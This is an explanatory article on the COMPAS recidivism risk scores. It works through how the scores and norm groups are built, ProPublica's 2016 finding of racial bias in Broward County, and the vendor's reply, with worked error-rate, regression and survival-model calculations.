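# Racial bias in the COMPAS recidivism scores and what happens when people are ranked by them

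## What is COMPAS, and how does it score people?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that criminal justice agencies in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to offend again and to plan supervision and treatment. Northpointe developed it in 1998. In January 2017, the company merged with other justice technology firms and became equivant.

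COMPAS became widely known in May 2016, when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same for Black and white defendants. The dispute matters beyond the labels used in court, because the scores also rank people. An official with a limited number of places in a programme can take people from one end of the ranking, so any bias in the scores becomes a bias in who gets a place.

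Northpointe built COMPAS to predict risk and assess needs, according to its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a manual for the officials who administer the tool. The risk scales predict an outcome, such as a new offence. The need scales describe a person's circumstances (drug use, housing, work, friends with criminal records) so that a case manager can choose what to work on. Only a few of the full assessment's 41 scales are risk scales. Northpointe presents the results as support for professional judgement and expects staff to override the computed risk in about 10% of cases.

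### Where agencies use it

An agency can switch COMPAS scales on and off, so different officials see different parts of the tool. Northpointe made a separate scale for deciding whether to release a defendant before trial and on what conditions. That scale predicts failure to appear in court and new felony arrests while a case is pending, and it was developed from a study of felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that in Broward County, Florida, the source of the data in the 2016 dispute, most defendants answer the questionnaire when the jail books them.

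Judges receive the scores at sentencing through the presentence investigation, a background inquiry into the convicted person. Michigan has a manual for this use, the *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017). Defendants have challenged the practice in court.

Probation departments use the scores to divide up their work. Northpointe suggests that a department run only the violence and recidivism scales on everybody, then complete the full assessment for people who score moderate or high. People who score low therefore get less of the department's attention, which may help or harm them.

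Parole boards also see the scores. In New York, the Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* found that commissioners often denied release over vague public safety concerns that contradicted the corrections department's own COMPAS assessments. The board must explain its decision when it departs from the scores. In a case published by FindLaw, an administrative appeal overturned a November 2022 denial because the board had not explained why it set aside a prisoner's low scores. The board held a new hearing in September 2023 and denied release again.

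The firmest evidence of recent use comes from Wisconsin. In a reentry report for fiscal year 2025, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections says it uses COMPAS from intake onward to assess the risk of reoffending and identify needs, and that the results affect programme enrolment and how closely agents supervise a person. According to the department's web page *COMPAS*, the tool informs decisions from arrest to final discharge, with services going to moderate- and higher-risk people and as little as possible to low-risk ones. The department's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 63,618 people under community supervision on 30 June 2025, but this is the whole caseload, not the number of people scored with COMPAS.

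### From the questionnaire to a raw score

The full questionnaire has about 137 items. Some answers come from official records, such as age at first arrest, and others from an interview or the person's own written replies. Most items have no effect on the risk scores. A January 2018 journal article described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. In its reply, *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant stated that the great majority of these items are needs factors and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". The reply did not list the six.

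Northpointe's guide gives different totals, with 25 items behind the general recidivism scale and 28 behind the violent one. The figures are closer than they look, because one "input" may be a whole scale made of many questions. The formula for the violent scale, for example, has five terms. Two are ages and three are scales of 9, 11 and 5 items, so the five terms account for 27 of the 28 items.

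The general recidivism scale draws mainly on:

- prior criminal history
- criminal associates
- drug involvement
- early signs of juvenile delinquency

The Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) describes the same four domains. Northpointe originally built this scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment.

The violent recidivism scale predicts new offences against persons. It uses the person's current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, vocational and educational problems, and history of noncompliance (a record of breaking the terms of earlier supervision). The software multiplies each of these by a weight and adds up the results:

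violent raw score = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

The weights reflect how strongly each item was associated with new offences against persons in Northpointe's study data. The two minus signs mean that a higher age lowers the score. Northpointe's guide gives the form of the equation but not the values of the weights, so readers can see whether each item raises or lowers a score but cannot recompute one.

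Age has a large effect on the violent recidivism score. Northpointe gives the example of a hypothetical man of 51, first arrested at 33, with two earlier arrests for misdemeanour assault and one each for domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence. His record puts him in the top tenth for history of violence, but his violent recidivism score is in the third tenth from the bottom. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, the same record would put his score in the eighth tenth from the bottom. Conversely, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision can score medium or high without any arrests for violence. The current offence does not count towards the score, because Northpointe found that it did not help to predict general violent recidivism.

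Northpointe defends such results by saying that the scale sorts people into groups. It compares the method to car insurance, where a young man with poor credit may pay a high-risk premium even though he has never had an accident. By this reasoning, a high score means that the person resembles people who reoffended more often, and Northpointe says explicitly that the scales do not identify a particular high-risk individual.

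COMPAS does not use race as an input. None of the five terms in the violent formula is race, and the comparison groups for the next step are split by sex and type of correctional setting, not by race. The scores may still treat racial groups differently. Education and employment differ on average between racial groups in the United States, and arrest records depend on where and whom the police arrest as well as on who offends. A formula that uses these factors can therefore give Black and white defendants different average scores.

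### From the raw score to a decile and a label

A raw score is hard to interpret on its own. In Northpointe's national sample, raw scores on the general scale ran from −2.84 to 1.87, with an average of −0.29. The software therefore converts the raw score to a decile score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 by comparing the person with a reference population, which the company calls a norm group. It ranks the norm group's raw scores from lowest to highest, divides the ranking into ten roughly equal parts, and finds where the new person's raw score falls.

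Northpointe published the decile cut points derived from the national norm group of 7,381 people. Each figure below is the highest raw score that falls in its decile.

| Decile score | Label | General scale | Violent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | −1.30 | −2.90 |
| 2 | Low | −0.90 | −2.50 |
| 3 | Low | −0.70 | −2.20 |
| 4 | Low | −0.40 | −2.00 |
| 5 | Medium | −0.20 | −1.70 |
| 6 | Medium | 0.00 | −1.50 |
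| 7 | Medium | 0.20 | −1.20 |
| 8 | High | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| 9 | High | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 10 | High | 1.90 | 1.90 |

A person with a raw score of 0.25 on the general scale falls between 0.20 and 0.40, so their decile score is 8 and their label is High. The official sees the result as a bar on a chart. A sample result sheet from Northpointe has one bar each for violence, recidivism, failure to appear and community noncompliance, with the needs underneath.

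The deciles cover unequal ranges of raw scores. On the general scale, each decile from 5 to 9 covers only 0.2 raw points, while decile 1 covers about 1.5. Two people in decile 1 can therefore be further apart in raw score than a person in decile 5 and a person in decile 9.

A decile score ranks a person's raw score against those of a norm group. A score of 8 means that about 70% of the group had lower raw scores and about 20% had higher ones, not that the person has an 80% chance of rearrest. Northpointe warns that if the norm group consisted of very violent people, a low decile would not indicate a low risk of violence.

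The choice of norm group can therefore change a person's label. Northpointe says in a list of answers for customers that agencies choose the group with its guidance, and the options include prison, jail and probation groups and a composite of them all. Suppose an agency used a prison group in which every cut point was 0.3 higher than in the table (the figure is invented). The person with a raw score of 0.25 would drop from decile 8 to decile 6, and from High to Medium, with the same answers.

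The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, an undated draft, reports that 52.6% of the assessments in the national composite came from probation agencies, 33.8% from state prisons and parole agencies and 13.6% from jails. They were collected between January 2004 and November 2005, and about 62% of the people assessed were white and 25% Black. Compared with this group, people on probation and parole in Wisconsin scored lower across the scales and the state's prisoners scored higher. From 25 January 2016, the department instead compared people with 76,776 Wisconsin assessments, men with men and women with women, according to its notice to staff, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016). It expected only slight shifts and did not rescore anyone retroactively. Two people with identical answers could have received different deciles if one was assessed before that date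 and the other after it.

Follow-up data are needed to find out how often people at each decile are arrested again. The New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services followed 16,303 people who began probation outside New York City in 2009. About a tenth of them fell at each decile, as the method intends, and the rate of rearrest increased with each higher decile. These rates describe those probationers, however, and a score of 8 may correspond to a quite different risk in another county.

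### How to measure whether the labels are right

Researchers usually test COMPAS by comparing its scores with rearrest, meaning a new charge or arrest on record, most often within two years. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, because the police never learn of some offences and an arrest does not prove that the person committed one.

They also need a cutoff, the score at or above which a person counts as higher risk. ProPublica used 5 in its main analysis, which groups Medium and High together. Each person then falls into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented for a group of 100 people.

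| | Rearrest | No rearrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (5–10) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Low risk (1–4) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group who were rearrested, here 40 of 100, or 40%. It depends on the people and how they are policed, so changing the score cannot change it.

Two error rates group people by whether they were later rearrested. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a rearrest who had a higher-risk label (20 of 60, or 33%). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a rearrest who had a low-risk label (10 of 40, or 25%). Raising the cutoff can only move people from higher-risk to low-risk, so the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false negative rate rises or stays the same.

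The *positive predictive value* is the share of people labelled higher risk who were later rearrested (30 of 50, or 60%). The *negative predictive value* is the share of people labelled low risk who were not rearrested (40 of 50, or 80%).

The 20 people who were labelled higher risk but never arrested again are a third of everyone who was not arrested again and 40% of everyone labelled higher risk. A defendant who was not arrested again might care most about the first figure, while a judge looking at a label might care most about the second. Much of the argument over COMPAS is about which of these two groups to use as the denominator.

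The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well a score ranks people, without using a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counted as half. A score no better than a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering has an AUC of 1. We can roughly calculate the AUC for the invented table by treating "higher risk" and "low risk" as the only two scores. Pairing each of the 40 people who were rearrested with each of the 60 who were not gives 2,400 pairs. The rearrested person has the higher label in 30 × 40 = 1,200 pairs, and the two labels are the same in 1,000. The AUC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71.

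In its guide to COMPAS, Northpointe reports AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 from seven studies in Michigan, New York and California, most of them by the company's own researchers. It counts anything from 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong. A 2008 study by Fass, Heilbrun, DeMatteo and Fretz concluded that the tool's validity varied widely by ethnicity. Northpointe objected that only 276 people in the study had outcome data and that only one white person among them had reoffended. The objection is a good one, because the AUC for white people then depends entirely on how that one person's score compares with the others'.

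Another limit, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every Black defendant's score were two points too high, the AUC among Black defendants would not change, because their order would stay the same. Equal AUCs for two groups are therefore weak evidence that the scores treat the groups alike.

*Error-rate balance*, ProPublica's test, means that groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. *Predictive parity*, the vendor's test, means that they have equal predictive values at a given cutoff. *Calibration* means that at every score, the same share of each group is rearrested. If 55% of white defendants with a 7 are rearrested, then 55% of Black defendants with a 7 should be too. The share at 7 doesn't have to be 70%.

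Scores can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity. Suppose that everyone labeled higher-risk scores either 5 or 10, and that in each of two groups, 40% of people with a 5 and 80% of people with a 10 are rearrested. The scores are then calibrated at 5 and 10. If one group's higher-risk members are split evenly between the two scores, the label's positive predictive value for that group is 60%. If four fifths of the other group's higher-risk members have a 5 and one fifth have a 10, it is 48% for that group.

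## What did ProPublica find?

Among Broward County defendants who went two years without a rearrest, 44.9% of Black defendants had a higher-risk label, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk label, against 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on these four numbers. It also reported that, in the same data, a higher-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups.

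### How ProPublica built the data

ProPublica picked Broward because it is a large county that uses COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office handed over the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly uses the tool before trial, so ProPublica kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. These people also had scores for failure to appear in court, but ProPublica analysed only the general and violent recidivism scores.

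The scores didn't include whether people had reoffended, so ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, through 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. It matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth, which sometimes joined the wrong records. Jail and prison records showed when each person was locked up. ProPublica used the race recorded by the sheriff's office.

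ProPublica then looked for a new charge within two years, the period that Northpointe gives for its general scale. The new offence had to come after the one that led to the assessment and result in a jail booking. Misdemeanours counted, including driving with an expired licence, but traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing did not. For the violent score, ProPublica used the FBI's definition of violent crime: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

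### Why the samples differ

The number of people changes from one analysis to the next because each needs different information about them.

| Analysis | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Error tables | 7,214 | 6,454 |
| Regression | 6,172 | 4,020 |
| Survival model | 10,314 | 10,985 |

ProPublica put its database and code in a public repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, so others can reproduce its analysis. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had dropped the last 756 of the 11,757 people for no clear reason. ProPublica dropped another 670 because it could not find the criminal case behind their scores, which left 10,331 for the general score. The survival model can use nearly all of them because it follows each person for as long as the records allow.

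ProPublica's error tables classify each person by whether they were rearrested within two years. ProPublica kept people who were rearrested in that time and people who had spent more than two years outside jail and prison. Someone scored in October 2014 with no new charge by April 2016 had at most 18 months of follow-up, so ProPublica left that person out. But it kept people scored just as late who had been rearrested. This mistake inflates the base rates but, as Barenstein showed, barely changes the error rates.

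For the regression, ProPublica also needed to know whether the original charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, so it removed people whose arrest or charge date was more than 30 days from the assessment. For these people, it could not be sure which case the score belonged to. D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a Berkeley rerun of the analysis, starts from the 7,214 people, applies these filters and gets the same regression results.

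The violent error tables follow a similar two-year rule, but only a violent charge counts as a rearrest. So a person with a new drug charge and 18 months of follow-up appears in the general tables but not the violent ones.

### How the scores were spread

ProPublica first plotted the decile scores of Black and white defendants side by side. The counts below cover the 6,172 people in the regression sample and come from Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a software library that measures bias.

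| Decile score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 605 |
| 2 | 346 | 321 |
| 3 | 298 | 238 |
| 4 | 337 | 243 |
| 5 | 323 | 200 |
| 6 | 318 | 160 |
| 7 | 343 | 113 |
| 8 | 301 | 96 |
| 9 | 317 | 77 |
| 10 | 227 | 50 |
| Total | 3,175 | 2,103 |

White defendants are concentrated at the low scores, with about 29% scoring 1 and about 2% scoring 10. Black defendants are spread almost evenly across the ten scores, as a norm group is by construction. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or higher as higher risk, which gave that label to 58% of the Black defendants and 33% of the white defendants.

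This gap alone is weak evidence of bias, because 52% of the Black defendants in this sample were rearrested, compared with 39% of the white defendants. So ProPublica then compared the labels with whether each defendant was rearrested.

### The error tables

These are the full counts for the general score, with 5 as the cutoff.

| | Low risk (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no rearrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
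| Black, rearrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no rearrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, rearrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate uses the rows without a rearrest:

- Black defendants: 805 / 1,795 = 44.85%
- White defendants: 349 / 1,488 = 23.45%

The false negative rate uses the rows with one:

- Black defendants: 532 / 1,901 = 27.99%
- White defendants: 461 / 966 = 47.72%

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants to have been labeled low risk. Every row has more than 900 people, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of about 20 percentage points.

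To explain where the errors come from, ProPublica later compared the share of defendants COMPAS labeled higher-risk with the share who were rearrested. Among Black defendants, COMPAS labeled 59% higher-risk, but only 51% were rearrested. Among white defendants, it labeled 35% higher-risk, and 39% were rearrested. The number of higher-risk labels minus the number of rearrests always equals the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives. For Black defendants, there were 273 more labels than rearrests (2,174 − 1,901 = 805 − 532 = 273). For white defendants, there were 112 fewer (854 − 966 = 349 − 461 = −112).

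The two groups look more alike when the same table is read by column. Of the 2,174 Black defendants labeled higher-risk, 1,369 were rearrested, a positive predictive value of 63%. For white defendants, it was 59% (505 of 854). ProPublica used these figures to say that COMPAS "correctly predicted recidivism" at roughly the same rate for both groups, and the 61% it gave for everyone is also a positive predictive value (2,035 of 3,317). The wording suggests overall accuracy, which would also count the predictions for defendants labeled lower-risk.

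ProPublica confused two error rates in its reply to Northpointe. It wrote that 45% of Black defendants labelled higher risk were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are false positive rates, meaning the percentage of defendants without a rearrest who were labelled higher risk. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no rearrest, so by that measure the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

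ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a related mistake with the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with a rearrest who had the label divided by the share of people without a rearrest who had it. The ratio is 1.61 for Black defendants (72.0% / 44.8%) and 2.23 for white defendants (52.3% / 23.5%), and the response concludes from this that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But the ratio only measures how much the label should change an estimate of the odds of rearrest, and those odds already differ before the label is known. They are 1,901 to 1,795 (1.06) for Black defendants and 966 to 1,488 (0.65) for white defendants. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratios gives odds of 1.70 and 1.45, which are equivalent to the 63% and 59% in the table. The label is more informative for white defendants, but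 Black defendants who have it are still rearrested slightly more often.

### Moving the cutoff to High

Northpointe objected to grouping Medium scores with High ones. ProPublica defended the grouping by noting that, according to Northpointe's own manual, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. When ProPublica reran the comparison counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

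ProPublica called this disparity starker. The ratio does grow, from about two to about three, but the gap shrinks from 21 to 11 percentage points. With either cutoff, Black defendants without a rearrest were still much more likely to have the label than white defendants without one, so the finding does not depend on which cutoff ProPublica used.

### The violent score

The violent score follows the same pattern, with far fewer rearrests behind it.

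| | Low risk (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no violent rearrest | 1,692 | 1,043 | 2,735 |
| Black, violent rearrest | 170 | 273 | 443 |
| White, no violent rearrest | 1,679 | 380 | 2,059 |
| White, violent rearrest | 129 | 77 | 206 |

The false positive rate is 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. The false negative rate is 38% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants, though the 63% is based on only 206 people.

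Angwin and colleagues called the score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20% of the people it marked as higher risk were rearrested for a violent crime within two years. The rate was 8% among people marked low risk and 11% overall (736 of 6,454), so the score does separate people to some degree. When an outcome is this rare, even a fairly good predictor will produce many false positives.

### Where the "45 per cent more likely" comes from

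The error tables leave open whether Black defendants got higher scores simply because they had longer records or were younger. ProPublica tried to answer this with a logistic regression, a method for estimating how several characteristics together change the odds of something. Here the "something" is a label of Medium or High, and p is its probability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.526 + 0.477 (if Black) + 0.221 (if female) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences) − 0.311 (if charged with a misdemeanour) + 0.686 (if rearrested within two years)

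The full model also has terms for the other racial groups. The coefficient for Black defendants, 0.477, is the one that matters here. Turning it into ProPublica's percentage takes a few steps:

1. Start with a person for whom every added term is zero: a white man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no later rearrest. His odds of a higher-risk label are e^−1.526 = 0.217, so his probability is 0.217 / 1.217, or about 0.18.
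2. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, multiply the odds by e^0.477 = 1.61. This is the odds ratio. His odds are 0.350, and his probability is 0.350 / 1.350, or about 0.26.
3. Divide the probabilities: 0.259 / 0.179 = 1.45. This is the relative risk, and it is the source of "45 percent more likely".

D-Lab's code does the same in one formula, where OR is the odds ratio and p₀ the reference probability:

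relative risk = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR) = 1.61 / (0.82 + 0.18 × 1.61) ≈ 1.45

The 45% therefore applies to one particular kind of defendant. For a white man of the same age and charge who had five prior offences and was later rearrested, the model predicts a 62% chance of a higher-risk label. For a Black man with the same history, it predicts a 73% chance. That is 17% more likely, although the odds ratio is still 1.61. Angwin and colleagues present the 45% as if it held for Black defendants generally, which overstates the gap for people with long records. The uncertainty in the odds ratio is modest, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.41 to 1.85.

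ProPublica calculated its "77 percent more likely" figure for the violent score in the same way. The coefficient is 0.659, which gives an odds ratio of 1.93. The reference probability is just under 10%, so the comparison is between roughly 10% and 17%.

Age had a larger effect than race in both models. A defendant under 25 was 2.5 times as likely as one aged 25 to 45 to get a higher general score, and 6.4 times as likely to get a higher violent score. Women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get a higher general score, which surprised ProPublica because women were rearrested less often.

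Race is not an input to COMPAS, so the race coefficient in ProPublica's regression cannot be the effect of race inside the formula. The regression has no variables for drug involvement or criminal associates, both of which feed into the general scale, so the coefficient includes any average difference between the groups on these items. Northpointe thought the model was misspecified. ProPublica replied that it was only asking whether age, sex, criminal record and later rearrest could account for the racial gap in scores, and it found that they could not.

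It is harder to tell whether the remaining gap is unfair, because including later rearrest in the model only partly controls for risk. A man with a 60% risk and a man with a 30% risk can both go two years without an arrest. If the questionnaire picks up real differences in risk that the regression leaves out, the coefficient for Black defendants would be positive even if the score were accurate for both groups. The result is good evidence that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records, but much weaker evidence that those scores were too high.

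### Rearrest over time

ProPublica also fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares how quickly people in different groups are rearrested. Follow-up starts on the day of the assessment and ends at a new offence or on 1 April 2016, excluding time in jail or prison. Someone followed for 15 months contributes 15 months of information, so the model can use people whom the error tables have to leave out.

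At any given time, people labelled High were 3.5 times as likely to be rearrested as people labelled Low. Northpointe's own study had found a ratio of 5.6. ProPublica took both results as evidence that the score has predictive value.

High-risk white defendants had 3.61 times the rearrest rate of low-risk white defendants. For Black defendants, the ratio was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score performs differently by race, but the p-value for that difference is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so I would treat the conclusion as suggestive.

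The smaller ratio also has a seemingly benign explanation. Low-risk Black defendants were rearrested at 1.32 times the rate of low-risk white defendants, so high-risk Black defendants are compared with a higher baseline. Black defendants had the higher rearrest rate at every risk label. ProPublica found no significant difference between the groups for the violent score.

Within two years, 61.2% of men labelled High were rearrested, compared with 47.5% of women with the same label. Northpointe sells a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

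### Ranking and overall accuracy

Concordance, the counterpart of AUC for data with a time element, is the share of pairs in which the person with the earlier rearrest also had the higher score. For the general score, it was 63.6% with the three labels and 66.4% with the ten deciles. For the violent score, it was 65.1%. Northpointe had reported 68% in its own study, and it says 70% is the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

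The figures were almost identical by race, at 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants, so COMPAS ordered people within each group about equally well. As with the AUC, this would still be true if every score in one group were too high.

Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that were correct, is also similar: the error tables give (990 + 1,369) / 3,696 = 63.8% for Black defendants and (1,139 + 505) / 2,454 = 67.0% for white defendants. Responsibly gets 64.9% and 67.2% on the regression sample.

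These percentages are less impressive compared with simple alternatives. Predicting that no white defendant would be rearrested would have been right 60.6% of the time, and predicting that every Black defendant would be rearrested would have been right 51.4% of the time. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid showed 400 online participants short descriptions of defendants from a public COMPAS dataset. The participants' predictions were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

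## How did the vendor reply?

Northpointe, now called equivant, replied on 8 July 2016 with *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, a 37-page report by its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, who reanalysed ProPublica's Broward data. A summary on the company's website, *Response to ProPublica*, says it "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Northpointe argued that the higher-risk label satisfies predictive parity and that the scores ranked people equally well within each group, which it calls accuracy equity.

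### What an official can know

Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan start from the position of a judge or probation officer reading the score, who knows the label but not whether the person will be rearrested. The false positive rate describes only people who were not rearrested, and the official can't yet tell whether this defendant will be one of them, so they can only ask how often the label is wrong for people who have it. Northpointe called these mistakes "target population errors". It called false positive and false negative rates "model errors" and considered them "of no practical use" to someone assessing an offender.

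The two kinds of error can differ a lot because the second kind doesn't account for the base rate. Suppose a label correctly flags 70% of the people who will be rearrested and wrongly flags 20% of those who won't. In a group where 10% are rearrested, 72% of the flagged people are false alarms. In a group where half are rearrested, only 22% are.

For the general score in Broward County, with 5 as the cutoff, Northpointe's preferred errors are:

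| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, not rearrested | 37% | 41% |
| Labelled low risk, rearrested | 35% | 29% |

Northpointe described ProPublica's unequal error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. The 37% and 41% figures reflect ProPublica's mistake about the follow-up period. With Barenstein's corrected counts, they become 45% and 51%.

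ProPublica replied that Northpointe was looking at the scores from its customers' point of view, which differs from that of a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the same system could be unbiased for the person passing sentence and biased for the person receiving it. ProPublica responded to the point about base rates by citing its regression, which adjusts for later rearrest, and its likelihood ratios of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. Those ratios cannot show which group's higher-risk labels are correct more often.

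In *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton (2019) notes that Northpointe's 2017 guide to COMPAS cited similar false positive and true positive rates across groups in a California county as evidence of fairness. The company cannot reasonably dismiss the same rates as useless when they are unfavorable. Hamilton also did not find the terms "model error" and "target population error" in the company's public documents from before the dispute. Still, whether the argument about what an official knows is sound does not depend on who makes it or why.

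### Equal AUCs and the smoothed curves

Northpointe reported an AUC of 0.69 for both Black and white defendants. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives a similar AUC, 0.68, for a model built on the raw COMPAS scores and race of about 11,000 Broward defendants, which is in line with studies of COMPAS elsewhere.

The AUC is the area under an ROC curve, which plots the share of rearrested people who score at or above each possible cutoff against the false positive rate at that cutoff. Northpointe drew the curves for the two groups and argued that they were nearly the same. ProPublica objected that the company had smoothed them. Smoothing suits a continuous measure, but decile scores are whole numbers. ProPublica said that its own unsmoothed plot showed clear differences between the groups.

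The smoothing matters less than either side suggested. Two groups can have the same ROC curve and still have very different error rates, because the same cutoff can fall at different points on it. At a cutoff of 5, the false positive rate is 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, and the true positive rates are 52% and 72%. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) reports that the deciles separate people about equally well within each group, yet the gaps in the two error rates, averaged over the whole range of scores, are 0.16 and 0.15.

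Equal AUCs therefore do not undermine ProPublica's finding. As Hamilton noted, Northpointe's use of them is also hard to reconcile with its first argument, because AUC is computed entirely from the error rates the company had dismissed.

### Objections to ProPublica's method

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had presented one kind of error rate as another. The main table in *Machine Bias* put 44.9% for Black defendants beside the words "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend". A reader would naturally take this to mean that 44.9% of the Black defendants labeled higher risk did not reoffend, but that figure is 37%. The 44.9% is the false positive rate, which is the percentage labeled higher risk among Black defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica answered "Not so", and said that it had reported differences in true and false positive rates. The table's false positive rates were correct,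 but the caption was easy to misread, and ProPublica misread it the same way in its reply.

Dieterich and colleagues also objected to the regression behind "45 percent more likely". That model treats the risk label as the outcome and later rearrest as one of the predictors, so it uses an event that came after the assessment to help explain the assessment. They said the standard test instead treats rearrest as the outcome and uses the score, race and an interaction between them as predictors.

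ProPublica compared Black and white defendants who had the same outcome, and the Black defendants did score higher. Hamilton calculated that among defendants who were rearrested, the average decile was 6.24 for Black defendants and 4.72 for white defendants. Among those who were not rearrested, the averages were 4.22 and 2.94. The standard test instead compares Black and white defendants who have the same score and checks whether they were rearrested equally often.

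In defending its regression, ProPublica also claimed that, after adjusting for factors such as age and prior crimes, Black defendants with higher scores were "less risky than comparable white defendants". ProPublica's published survival model, which has rearrest as its outcome, contradicts this. For people labelled High, the coefficients for race and for the interaction between race and the High label add up to 0.279 − 0.190 = 0.089, so Black defendants were rearrested at e^0.089 = 1.09 times the rate of white defendants. For people labelled Medium, the ratio was 1.11. The proportional increase in the rearrest rate from Low to High was smaller for Black defendants. The model also omits age, sex and prior offences, which ProPublica had said a proper comparison needs.

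Several of Northpointe's smaller complaints made little difference. Northpointe found overlapping time intervals in the survival data, and ProPublica conceded the error, which affected four people out of 10,985. Northpointe also suggested that the deciles might have come from different norm groups. ProPublica answered that it had used the labels the defendants were given, which is the right choice for studying how the tool worked in Broward County.

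### Where to put the cutoff

Northpointe also objected that treating Medium scores as higher risk inflates the false positive rate. ProPublica reran its analysis counting only High scores as higher risk and still found a wide gap between the groups.

Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp made the same objection in a separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), published in the journal *Federal Probation*. They said that the pattern changed somewhat when analysts tried both cutoffs, as good practice requires. Their own results for the general score are:

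| | Cutoff 5, white | Cutoff 5, Black | Cutoff 8, white | Cutoff 8, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 22% | 42% | 5% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 28% | 80% | 62% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Negative predictive value | 71% | 65% | 65% | 56% |

Both error rates still differ widely by race at a cutoff of 8, which supports ProPublica on this point. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates across the range of cutoffs. She added that a cutoff as high as 8 fits badly with how people seem to weigh the two errors. Estimates put missing someone who reoffends at 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, and a cutoff of 8 misses most of the people who were rearrested.

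Moving the cutoff also has mixed results on Northpointe's own test. The positive predictive values move closer together, but the gap in negative predictive values grows from 6 percentage points to 9.

### The rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

Flores worked at California State University, Bakersfield, Bechtel at the Crime and Justice Institute, and Lowenkamp at the Administrative Office of the United States Courts. They wrote that they endorsed neither COMPAS nor the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a mistaken charge of bias would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment, efforts that might benefit Black Americans most.

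Northpointe also argued that ProPublica had tested the tool on the wrong people, because the recidivism scales were developed for people under supervision after conviction and the Broward defendants were awaiting trial. But Broward County did use the scales on these defendants. If the scales don't suit them, that is a criticism of the county, and ProPublica was right to study what the county did.

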